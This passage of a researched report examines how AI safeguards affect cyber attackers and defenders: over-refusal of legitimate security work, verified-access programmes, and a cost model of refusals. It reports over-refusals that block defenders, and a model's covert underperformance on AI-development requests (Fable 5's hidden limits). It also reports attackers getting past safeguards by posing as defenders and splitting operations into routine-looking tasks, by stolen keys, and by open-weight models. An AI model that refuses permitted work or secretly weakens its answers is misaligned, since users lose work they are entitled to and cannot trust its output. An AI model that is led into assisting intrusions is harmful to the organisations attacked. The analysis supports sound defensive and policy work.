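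The most important assumption here is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone first has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

The best evidence on AI-assisted bug finding comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were probably on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

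Companies can move faster when they fix their own code, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept the repair. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

An outside check suggests that open-source repairs were still slow in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but even Anthropic's higher count of patches is a small fraction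 of the total findings.

A patch then has to reach the people who need it. CyberScoop reports that the organisations in Verizon's annual study of data breaches took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%. This is a serious weakness because 31% of breaches now begin with a software flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that flaws have overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way in for the first time.

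Attackers, meanwhile, have become quicker. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that, by Google's figures, the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. This doesn't show that most attacks come before the patch, because a few flaws that attackers had secretly exploited for months could greatly lower the average.

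Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites VulnCheck figures showing that half of the flaws had a confirmed attack within 80 days of becoming public, compared with 120 days the year before. That must mean half of the flaws that attackers used at all, since they use very few. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI in the first half of 2026, only 14 (1.3%) had a confirmed attack, about the same rate as for other flaws.

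This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders find and publish, but it is much weaker evidence about the ones attackers find, because a criminal who uses AI to find a flaw won't report it or the model's role.

It is also unclear how much of the attackers' speed comes from AI. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) says the firm doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. The trend towards earlier attacks also began years before AI models could write decent exploits.

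The second half of 2026 looks worse. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two bugs that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim's systems less than four hours after starting work. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The article appeared in the newsletter of an investment firm, which has its own reasons to stress the danger, but the details are specific. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so refusals by the leading American models didn't prevent the campaign.

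Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November Google found an AI framework built to turn security patches into exploits. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and anyone who waits 43 days to install the patch is still running that version until then.

### What favours each side

Defenders have some advantages that attackers can't easily copy. They usually have the source code for their own programs, and AI developers sometimes give them access to a new model before its public release. Repairs also last, because once everyone has installed one, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whatever model the attacker has.

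Defenders also control the systems under attack. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person to confirm before anyone deletes important files. A very fast attacking agent loses much of its advantage if it has to wait for a person to respond. Defenders can also run powerful AI on large servers, while an attacker inside their network may have to work slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

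The attacker's main advantage is that one flaw may be enough, while a defender has to protect everything. CNAS argues that this could become very expensive for defenders if the best results require running a model for hours. Suppose a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per program. A company with 2,000 programs would pay $2 million to search them all, while an attacker could search five for $5,000. The price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the same report, but the newest models remain expensive, and a company would want those if attackers had them too.

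Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. A criminal can try again if an attack crashes, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may cause the same damage an attacker would. Lohn therefore wants funding, benchmarks and news coverage to reward AI developers and researchers for reliability more than for originality. Unpredictable refusals also make a model unreliable, and they affect defenders who often have to complete a whole list of dull tasks without missing one.

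Neither set of advantages clearly outweighs the other. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) identifies 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer". CNAS judged in September 2025 that AI had helped defenders on balance so far, but warned that high running costs, fully automated attacks and unreliable models could reverse this. Both assessments came before Mythos Preview. More recently, Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicted short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula would also suggest.

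The answer may also depend on the victim. An article in Lawfare argues that automation makes the least difference when state-backed hackers attack large, rich organisations, because those organisations have plenty of data to train their own AI. A school, by contrast, has little data and perhaps one part-time technician.

If a security team already has hundreds of known flaws waiting for repair, a model that refuses to look for another does little harm, but one that refuses to help with the repairs lengthens the queue. Anthropic's stricter classifier of July 2026, which interrupted more debugging, may therefore have harmed defenders more per refusal than the company's limits on searching for new flaws did.

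### A simple model of who loses more

To compare the two sides, let s be the share of a side's work that a model refuses. Let L be the fraction of that work's value the side loses after turning to its next-best tool, and V the total value at stake. (This s is a share of requests, unlike the s that stood for an attack's chance of success in the previous section.) Each side's loss is

s × L × V

It makes sense to measure V in harm to potential victims. For attackers, V is the harm they could do with the model's help, and for defenders it is the harm they could prevent with that help. The best refusals for public safety are then those that reduce V a lot for attackers and only a little for defenders.

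Suppose V is the same for both sides. The model refuses 80% of attackers' requests, but attackers have good alternatives and lose only 10% of the value of the refused work. It refuses 12% of defenders' requests, and defenders lose half the value of theirs because they have nothing else ready. The table shows both sides' losses and how the result changes under other assumptions. The numbers are invented, although 12% is close to the refusal rate in the student competition.

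| Situation | Attackers lose | Defenders lose | Refusals favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% | 0.12 × 0.50 = 6% | Defence |
| Open-weight models improve, but defenders can't switch to them | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.12 × 0.50 = 6% | Attack |
| Open-weight models improve, and defenders can switch | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.6% | Defence |
| The model refuses both sides equally often | 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% | Attack |

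In the first three rows, the model refuses attackers nearly seven times as often as defenders. Refusals therefore favour attack only if a refused defender loses nearly seven times as much of the work's value as a refused attacker. That could easily happen if the attacker has an open-weight model running and the defender has never installed one, but not if both switch to the same model and do equally well with it.

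The last row resembles exploit writing, which Anthropic's policy blocks for everyone without special access. When a safeguard refuses both sides equally often, the side with the worse alternative loses more. But equal V may be a poor assumption here. If attackers could do ten times as much harm with exploits as defenders could prevent with them, the attackers' loss would be 80 and the defenders' 40, so refusing both would be right.

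The model also uses averages, which can mislead. An attack often takes several steps, and it may fail completely if the attacker's substitute tool can't do one of them. In July, Kimi K3 couldn't write a single exploit that ran any code in Chrome's engine, so an attacker who relied on it for one would have failed, however good it was at the other steps. Averages can also hide how much a delay harms defenders. Two hours is a nuisance during a routine check but a disaster while an intruder is copying the customer database.

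### Are defenders at an asymmetric disadvantage?

After the Hugging Face attack, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". He said the gap would widen as open-weight models improved, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Campbell and colleagues had made a stronger claim in their competition study in March, that attackers with unrestricted tools "face no constraints" and that refusals therefore invert the intended security benefit.

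In the model's terms, Campbell and colleagues set the attackers' L at zero. If that were right, every refusal to a defender would be a pure loss. But Google has caught attackers using stolen accounts and automatic sign-ups, which they wouldn't bother with if they could do equally well without the best hosted models. The paper's conclusion gives another reason for setting L at zero, which is that attackers can use jailbreaks. But jailbreaks would lower s instead of L, and they also take time, at least on the better-guarded models. The study recorded only defenders' questions, so it provides no evidence on what attackers lose.

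Olejnik's version is more careful because it applies only where attackers have capable alternatives. The prediction of a widening gap is less convincing. Better open-weight models help attackers get around refusals, but they do the same for defenders who can run them. Hugging Face, the company whose experience prompted the comment, got around refusals this way. The gap may narrow for companies like it as open-weight models improve, but it will probably widen for a school that can only use a hosted chatbot.

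The claim is strongest for ordinary work that open-weight models already do well, such as writing an exploit for a bug that became public four days ago. Refusing that work prevents little harm, and a small organisation that is refused help with understanding the same bug may have no good alternative. The claim is weakest for the hardest exploits, at least until open-weight models catch up. In July, refusing to write a browser exploit greatly hindered most attackers, and some of the defenders who most needed such exploits already had access to Mythos.

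Refusals hinder some defenders more than attackers, but there's no good evidence that they have tipped the overall balance towards attack. They probably matter less than slow patching. Even at Hugging Face, where refusals caused unusual trouble, they can account for less than about three days of delay, whereas organisations typically take six weeks to install a patch. Refusals matter more where they slow patching itself.

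### What nobody has measured

This judgement rests on comparing very different kinds of evidence. The defenders' s is the best-measured quantity, but the main study used models from 2024. No comparable study has measured the attackers' s from real attackers' requests. Laboratory tests show how often simple tricks get past a safeguard, but actual criminals may ask for different things and be more patient.

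Benchmarks give some idea of the attackers' L because they measure how much worse open-weight models are at particular tasks, but they don't measure how much less harm an attacker can do after switching to one. The defenders' L is largely unknown, even for Hugging Face. V is even harder to estimate because it depends on attacks that didn't happen.

No published study appears to have measured the net effect of refusals on attackers and defenders. Campbell and colleagues write that they calculated the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they don't report the result. It would have given a rough idea of whether refused teams did worse, which is part of the net effect. Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because stronger teams may ask more technical questions and therefore get more refusals.

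A better test would use a competition like the one studied, but randomly assign half of the defending teams a model with its normal safeguards and the other half the same model without them. The organisers would split the attackers the same way, but let them switch to an open-weight model, as real attackers can. Comparing the scores would show which side the safeguards hindered more, which is the question in dispute, although only in a game between students and hired attackers.

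### Why the model fits drug harm reduction poorly

Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance between attackers and defenders for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A question about whether two drugs are safe together usually involves no attacker, so the attacker's half of the model doesn't apply.

The defender's half of the model also fits drug questions poorly. In security, the model assumes that a refused team turns to something worse, so L is positive. After a refused drug question, L can be negative if the person turns from an unreliable chatbot to a reliable chart, or close to 1 if the person guesses. An average of these values would be of little use to a drug service.

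## Does checking who the user is solve the problem?

A penetration tester and an intruder may send a model the same request. Users can tell it who they are and whose permission they have, but an attacker can lie about both.

### Attackers who pose as defenders

In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They broke the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and the group got into a handful of its targets.

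The story was plausible because real security firms attack their clients' networks, often with the same freely available tools this group used. The attackers' sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic, which spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned victims.

A user's claim to work in security is reassuring only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. Suppose that 60% of attackers make the claim, because they expect a refusal, but only 20% of defenders do, because it doesn't occur to the rest that they need to. The claim then triples the odds that the user is malicious. A model would be right to respond more cautiously, however unfair that felt to an analyst who had told the truth. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

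### Does stating an occupation help?

In the student competition, claiming authorisation didn't reliably reduce refusals, and newer experiments give mixed results. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their benchmark's vulnerabilities and added one of four introductions to each request. These described the user as a student with a lab assignment, an engineer testing the company's own software, a penetration tester with a client's written permission, or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe tasks under every introduction, which made it less useful to defenders. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky tasks, which made it more useful to attackers. The researchers ran each request only once, so the smallest changes may be due to chance.

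Arguing with the model may be pointless anyway. When the researchers ran the whole benchmark without introductions, the closed models themselves declined only 28 times, and the other 5,586 refusals came from providers' filters and fallbacks.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested the common advice in prompting guides to begin by stating your role. They gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless questions on subjects such as violence and crime. Three refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel for a supreme court. Two of these, Gemma 4 and Apertus, refused these users more often than a user who told the models to ignore their restrictions.

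The researchers then had the models extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 and Apertus refused more paragraphs when the user claimed to work for a supreme court, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none either way. A law office might choose models this small to keep case files on its own computers, but the results are weak evidence about the leading hosted models.

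In health, models seem to take users' word for who they are, at least to some extent. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared 41 models' replies to the same mental-health cases from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional less often to clinicians, but still did so in about two-thirds of replies to them. That may be good advice when it means a specialist colleague, but a general suggestion to consult a professional sounds odd to a clinician.

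The table gives the rates from these experiments.

| Stated role | What the researchers measured | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, security engineer, penetration tester or benchmark researcher | Safe security requests that Opus 5.5 helped with | 53.4% | 37.0–50.7% |
| The same four roles | Risky security requests that GPT-5.6 Terra refused | 54.5% | 20.8–50.6% |
| Supreme court counsel | Paragraphs in English that Llama 3.1 refused | 18.8% | 69.0% |
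| Supreme court counsel | Paragraphs in German that Llama 3.1 refused | 25.6% | 28.5% |
| Supreme court counsel | Paragraphs in French that Apertus refused | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Clinician | Replies from 41 models that recommended a professional | 95% (patient or caregiver) | 66% |

A stated occupation can also make an answer less complete. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about quitting smoking and found that they gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. The two groups also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the claimed expertise may not be the cause. Some models are also easier to fool than others. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a study of questions about eating disorders, found that Qwen complied much more often when users falsely claimed professional authority, while Gemma mostly kept refusing.

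The choice of model and task may matter more than who is asking. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability on 16 open-weight models. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, an older Llama model refused 87.4% of the time and a newer one 0.1%. Personas made less difference in more capable models. The personas were demographic, though, and none of the experiments here tested a drug-outreach worker, a content moderator or an abuse investigator.

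### Anthropic's three tiers

With verified access, a developer checks users' documents instead of taking their word. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which had about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The project found over 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report summarised in BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*. Other security teams could apply for looser safeguards through a separate Cyber Verification Program.

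On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two into a new programme with three tiers. All three include the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme's help page, gives these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting intruders, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
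| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, an organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. It also confirms that its staff log in with a second factor and replace API keys at least every seven days. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie.

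Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A company's own testing team must prove that the company has a serious security programme and that the team has relevant skills, for example with professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

Approved users still face limits. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, and every tier forbids certain uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also warns them that they "may experience some model refusals and classifier blocks" for permitted work.

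Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this for its Fable or Mythos models can keep their exemption for internal work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a French trade report, describes the arrangement as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer monitoring to get rid of the filters.

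Anthropic's descriptions of who needs the programme are hard to reconcile. The help page says that anyone can use the ordinary models to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the launch announcement, says that safeguards on the ordinary models "block most cyber work". A developer blocked while patching code could reasonably be unsure which description is correct.

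### Daybreak, Fairwind and the biology programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme that accepted Hugging Face after its break-in, is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it.

The two levels cover different models. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or either GPT-6.2 model. A Blue user who wants fewer refusals therefore has to give up OpenAI's strongest models. Red reduces refusals on those models too and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. A newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

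Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on, and some safeguards may still block permitted work, even for Red users. Approval also doesn't exempt users from data retention.

Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, opened in September with more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). It offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model that works with Google's CodeMender agent to find and repair flaws. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get access first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company runs background checks on applicants and lets only their internal security teams use the model. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

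Access for biologists is more limited. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted researchers, but it is invite-only, according to IntuitionLabs. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

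### The case for verified access

Unlike taking a user's word, checking identity changes the odds that a request is malicious. In the earlier example, a developer with a 1% threshold would block a request with a 2% chance of being malicious. If half of the defenders who send such requests pass verification but only 1% of the attackers do, the chance of malice among verified users falls to about 0.04%, so the developer should let the request through.

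Among users who haven't passed the check, the chance that someone is an attacker rises to 3.9%, because many defenders have left that group. If 90% of defenders passed, it would rise to about 17%. These figures are invented, but any programme that admits defenders more often than attackers has this effect. A programme that works better therefore gives a developer more reason to be strict with the defenders still outside it.

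Verification also makes people accountable. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a verified user who does harm has already given their name. Anthropic can't restrict an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home, because that attacker doesn't need an account.

The programmes already reach many people, and the developers subsidise some of their work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of users at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI also commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which it aims to use up within six months. Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers get priority. Part of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so the commitment probably costs the company less than that, but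 the recipients still benefit.

Anthropic (2026) began offering similar help in October. One programme provides models and engineers to organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and another gives open-source projects free, regular security scans. A volunteer who only wants to know about a project's flaws can get a scan without having to justify the request to a chatbot.

This roughly follows *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders, including important organisations whose security is still weak, better access to AI than attackers get. These organisations need more than permission to use a model, because they may have nobody who can act on what it finds.

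### Do the programmes reduce refusals, and do attackers get in?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published refusal rates for the same work before and after approval. The programmes should reduce refusals, since that is their purpose, but vetted users told reporters in July that they still got inconsistent treatment. Running Saebo and colleagues' benchmark on an ordinary account and an approved one would show clearly how much approval changes the refusal rate.

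In a German blog post, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of a Claude Code session in September and Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer applied for verification and seems to have got access the same day. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and it happened under the older programme.

The evidence of abuse is also thin, and it comes from the companies that run the programmes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on the Mythos models, which were open only to vetted organisations. This is mildly reassuring about the vetting, but Anthropic can report only the abuse it detects.

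Two cases in the report suggest how an attacker might get past an identity check. In one, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had belonged to a verified team, the thieves might also have worked under that team's looser safeguards. Anthropic's seven-day rule would have cut them off within a week, and from 15 December Defense Access won't allow long-lived keys.

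In the other case, which is harder to guard against, an extortionist claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the same person had broken into and extorted. Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters, so if the claim is true, this person could honestly have applied as one. Checking a passport and a record of bounties can establish who someone is and that they are skilled, but not what they will do next.

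### Who is left out, and who pays more

- **Free users and people without papers.** Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid one. Both check individuals' identity. Anthropic asks for a physical government document, so a refugee without papers can't apply, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym for safety has to trust the company with a real name. OpenAI's applicants also need a hardware security key, a small device for logging in. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account.

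- **Individuals.** A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but neither is meant for offensive work. Fairwind is for organisations.

- **Small testing firms.** A firm qualifies for Red Team Access if it has a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without one of these or a similar proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Someone who runs a firm alone can't provide two testers, however good the work is.

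- **Firms that serve clients.** Approval from Anthropic covers a firm's internal work only. To use the models for clients, the firm has to apply again, which it can do only after it has been accepted to a tier. If Anthropic met its targets, a testing firm would wait two weeks for Red Team Access and then about a week for client work. Its staff must also review everything before the client sees it. A firm that waits until a client has been hacked has left it too late.

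- **Organisations that can't let a provider keep their data.** Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but that option isn't generally available yet. Those without an exemption must meanwhile accept retention or stay out.

- **Defenders outside the United States.** OpenAI's subsidies start with American organisations, although the company plans to extend them to partner countries. Anyone who wants Specialized Access to test a foreign power grid has to go through a review involving the US government. Some governments may not want a foreign power to know which of their systems need testing.

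OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak members use the programme for clients either, but it has a separate partner programme for that. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names mostly large partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and CrowdStrike. The client never gets direct access to the model. A company without a security team can therefore benefit from Daybreak by paying one of these firms, while a small competitor of theirs that isn't a partner has to do without it. The arrangement has safety advantages, since the partner's staff can check the work and keep logs.

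### Developers who sometimes do security work

The programmes are a poor fit for programmers like the furious engineer who was blocked in November. Defense Access is for security teams and other employees who "regularly do security work". Most programmers do some security work, but few would describe it as their job.

In ./techtipsy, the engineer objects to needing approval to protect their own product, and to the wait, the passport check and the loss of any data-retention exemption. Criminals don't apply for approval. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3 on European servers. The model confirmed that the flaw was real, helped fix it and checked the repair.

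Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days, and some organisations can keep their exemptions. A kitchen knife can't be used to break into 395 organisations, which weakens the engineer's comparison between the model and a knife that anyone can buy without applying to a company.

The main complaint is harder to dismiss because, by Anthropic's account, people don't need verification to patch known issues, and its usage policy doesn't prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German news report, notes that the post doesn't name the Claude model involved. But the post got over 500 points on the forum Hacker News, so the frustration is probably common.

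According to the post, the engineer had earlier needed to find out whether public attack code could be adapted against their own services, and Defense Access does cover that kind of check. A programmer can move from fixing a bug to testing an attack on it within minutes, and may not notice the change until the model stops helping.

A block can also surprise a user who never mentioned security. Van de Meer explains that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A user blocked because of a file or search result may not know what to explain in an application.

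If the developer works for a company, the owner or administrator of the company's account has to apply, so the developer may wait much longer for an internal decision than for the two-day review that follows. Switching to another model is quicker for a one-line fix.

### No equivalent for the other professions

None of the three companies appears to offer verified access designed for harm-reduction workers, content moderators or abuse investigators. The security programmes incidentally help a few of them. A charity that takes apart stalking software to protect victims is doing malware analysis, so it could probably apply for Defense Access. OpenAI counts law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. But both programmes change only the cyber safeguards, so neither is meant to help an investigator whose request to summarise threatening messages is refused.

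Moderators may need verification least, since their employers can often switch models or have the filters loosened.

Harm-reduction workers have a better case for a similar programme, at least where toxicology filters catch their questions. The biology programmes fit them poorly because they select laboratories and research institutions, not services such as needle exchanges. Nurses may not need a programme, since Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards for clinical work without asking anyone to prove their profession.

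Verification would also be awkward in drug services. Many outreach workers are volunteers, and some use drugs themselves. Where that is a crime, they may not want to give a company their passport along with a record of their questions. A registered charity could apply for its staff, but its clients would still have to use an ordinary chatbot at night and on weekends. The main danger in an overdose question is that the person asking may be the one who gets hurt, and a developer can't learn much about that risk from an identity check.

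## What could developers and governments change?

Verification programmes leave out many defenders, who still depend on how accurately safeguards classify ordinary requests. Developers could improve that accuracy or change what happens after a safeguard blocks a request.

### Judging what the answer would do

In February 2026 Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the testing company Irregular, proposed that developers judge a cyber request by its technical content and ignore the user's stated purpose. They had found that leading models were inconsistent. Three of the models refused to help copy users' posts from a website that blocks bots, but agreed to download a company's password files and wipe the activity logs.

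Their framework scores each request on five criteria. The table applies it to two of their examples. In one, a user wants to run a script whenever someone logs into Windows. In the other, a user wants to load software whenever a Cisco Meraki device, a type of office network equipment, starts up.

| Criterion | What it measures | Windows request | Cisco request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Meaningful | Meaningful |
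| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do, and how hard it would be to detect or reverse | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Apprentice (about 1–3 years) | Expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's protection | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

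Both requests concern persistence, the technique behind the run key. MITRE's catalogue puts them under the same heading, so a rule based on the catalogue would treat them alike. Either answer would give an attacker the main technical part of keeping a foothold, so both are rated "meaningful". But antivirus software would probably notice a malicious script on a Windows computer, and administrators routinely set up harmless scripts of the same kind. Detection is weaker on network equipment, and few people have a good reason to ask about persistence there. It also takes expertise, so the answer would give most attackers something they couldn't manage alone.

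The developer then has to turn the scores into a rule. A rule that allowed common, low-risk requests would allow the Windows user's request and refuse the Cisco user's. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies would refuse both, because it requires at least moderate defensive benefit as well as low risk. It also refuses a request to tighten a company's DNS settings, which direct its web and email traffic. The most permissive policy allows too much, including a request to switch off alarms for certain data transfers outside working hours, which would help an intruder.

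Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three, and they acknowledge that the strictest would block too much. The framework can't settle how much risk to accept. But if a developer published its scores and its rule, outsiders could see and dispute its decision.

There is little evidence yet that using this framework would reduce mistakes. The experts who built it looked for pairs of requests that had the same scores but seemed to deserve different answers, and added criteria until they found no more obvious pairs. They didn't train a safeguard on the framework and compare the results. They also disagreed about some scores, such as how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where a Windows network stores its users' passwords. A developer would have to pay several experts to label each example before it could train a classifier.

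Attackers could still split an operation into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 did. Linder and colleagues concede that the developer must look for patterns across requests as well as score each one. The frequency criterion also counts against unusual work, such as when an investigator at a power station needs to ask something that hardly anyone asks.

### Publishing both kinds of error

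Campbell and colleagues want safety tests to measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests and how much this harms the user's work. Most tests count only the harmful requests that get through. Developers would need to publish the two error rates together, because either is easy to improve alone by making the model refuse more or fewer requests. FORTRESS, an earlier benchmark led by one of the same researchers, already measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks.

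The rates should be broken down by profession and task, since an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for defenders. Estimating a 5% refusal rate to within one percentage point requires about 1,800 requests, so covering all eight security tasks in the competition study would take about 14,600. Anthropic already has some of what it needs to do this, because it picked out purely defensive sessions to test Fable 5.1.

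Developers would bear most of the cost of having reviewers read blocked conversations, but users would lose some privacy. That may be acceptable for a question about a firewall but not for one about a client's drug use. Helplines could instead write test questions based on typical calls, though someone would have to pay for their time.

Detailed figures might show attackers where a developer's safeguards are weakest, but this risk seems modest because attackers can try the model themselves. A bigger problem is that a developer could choose easy questions to make its model look good. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could prevent this by keeping its own set of questions secret.

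### Telling users about a block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with some of its safeguards hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the system card about requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them. Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user.

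*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would get the same fallback as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology.

Making safeguards visible may lead to more blocks of legitimate work. An attacker who can see a block can reword the request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to withstand repeated attempts and may need a wider safety margin. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it launch quickly "with very few false positives".

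Suppose, for illustration, that out of 10,000 answers a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 5 and a visible one wrongly blocks 50. If each block delays the user by ten minutes, the visible safeguard causes 500 minutes of delay. The hidden safeguard does less harm only if a weakened answer is, on average, less harmful than a 100-minute delay. That may be true for a programmer's routine question, but it is probably false for an investigator who trusts an incomplete list of stolen passwords. Defenders might therefore reasonably prefer a visible safeguard even if it makes more mistakes.

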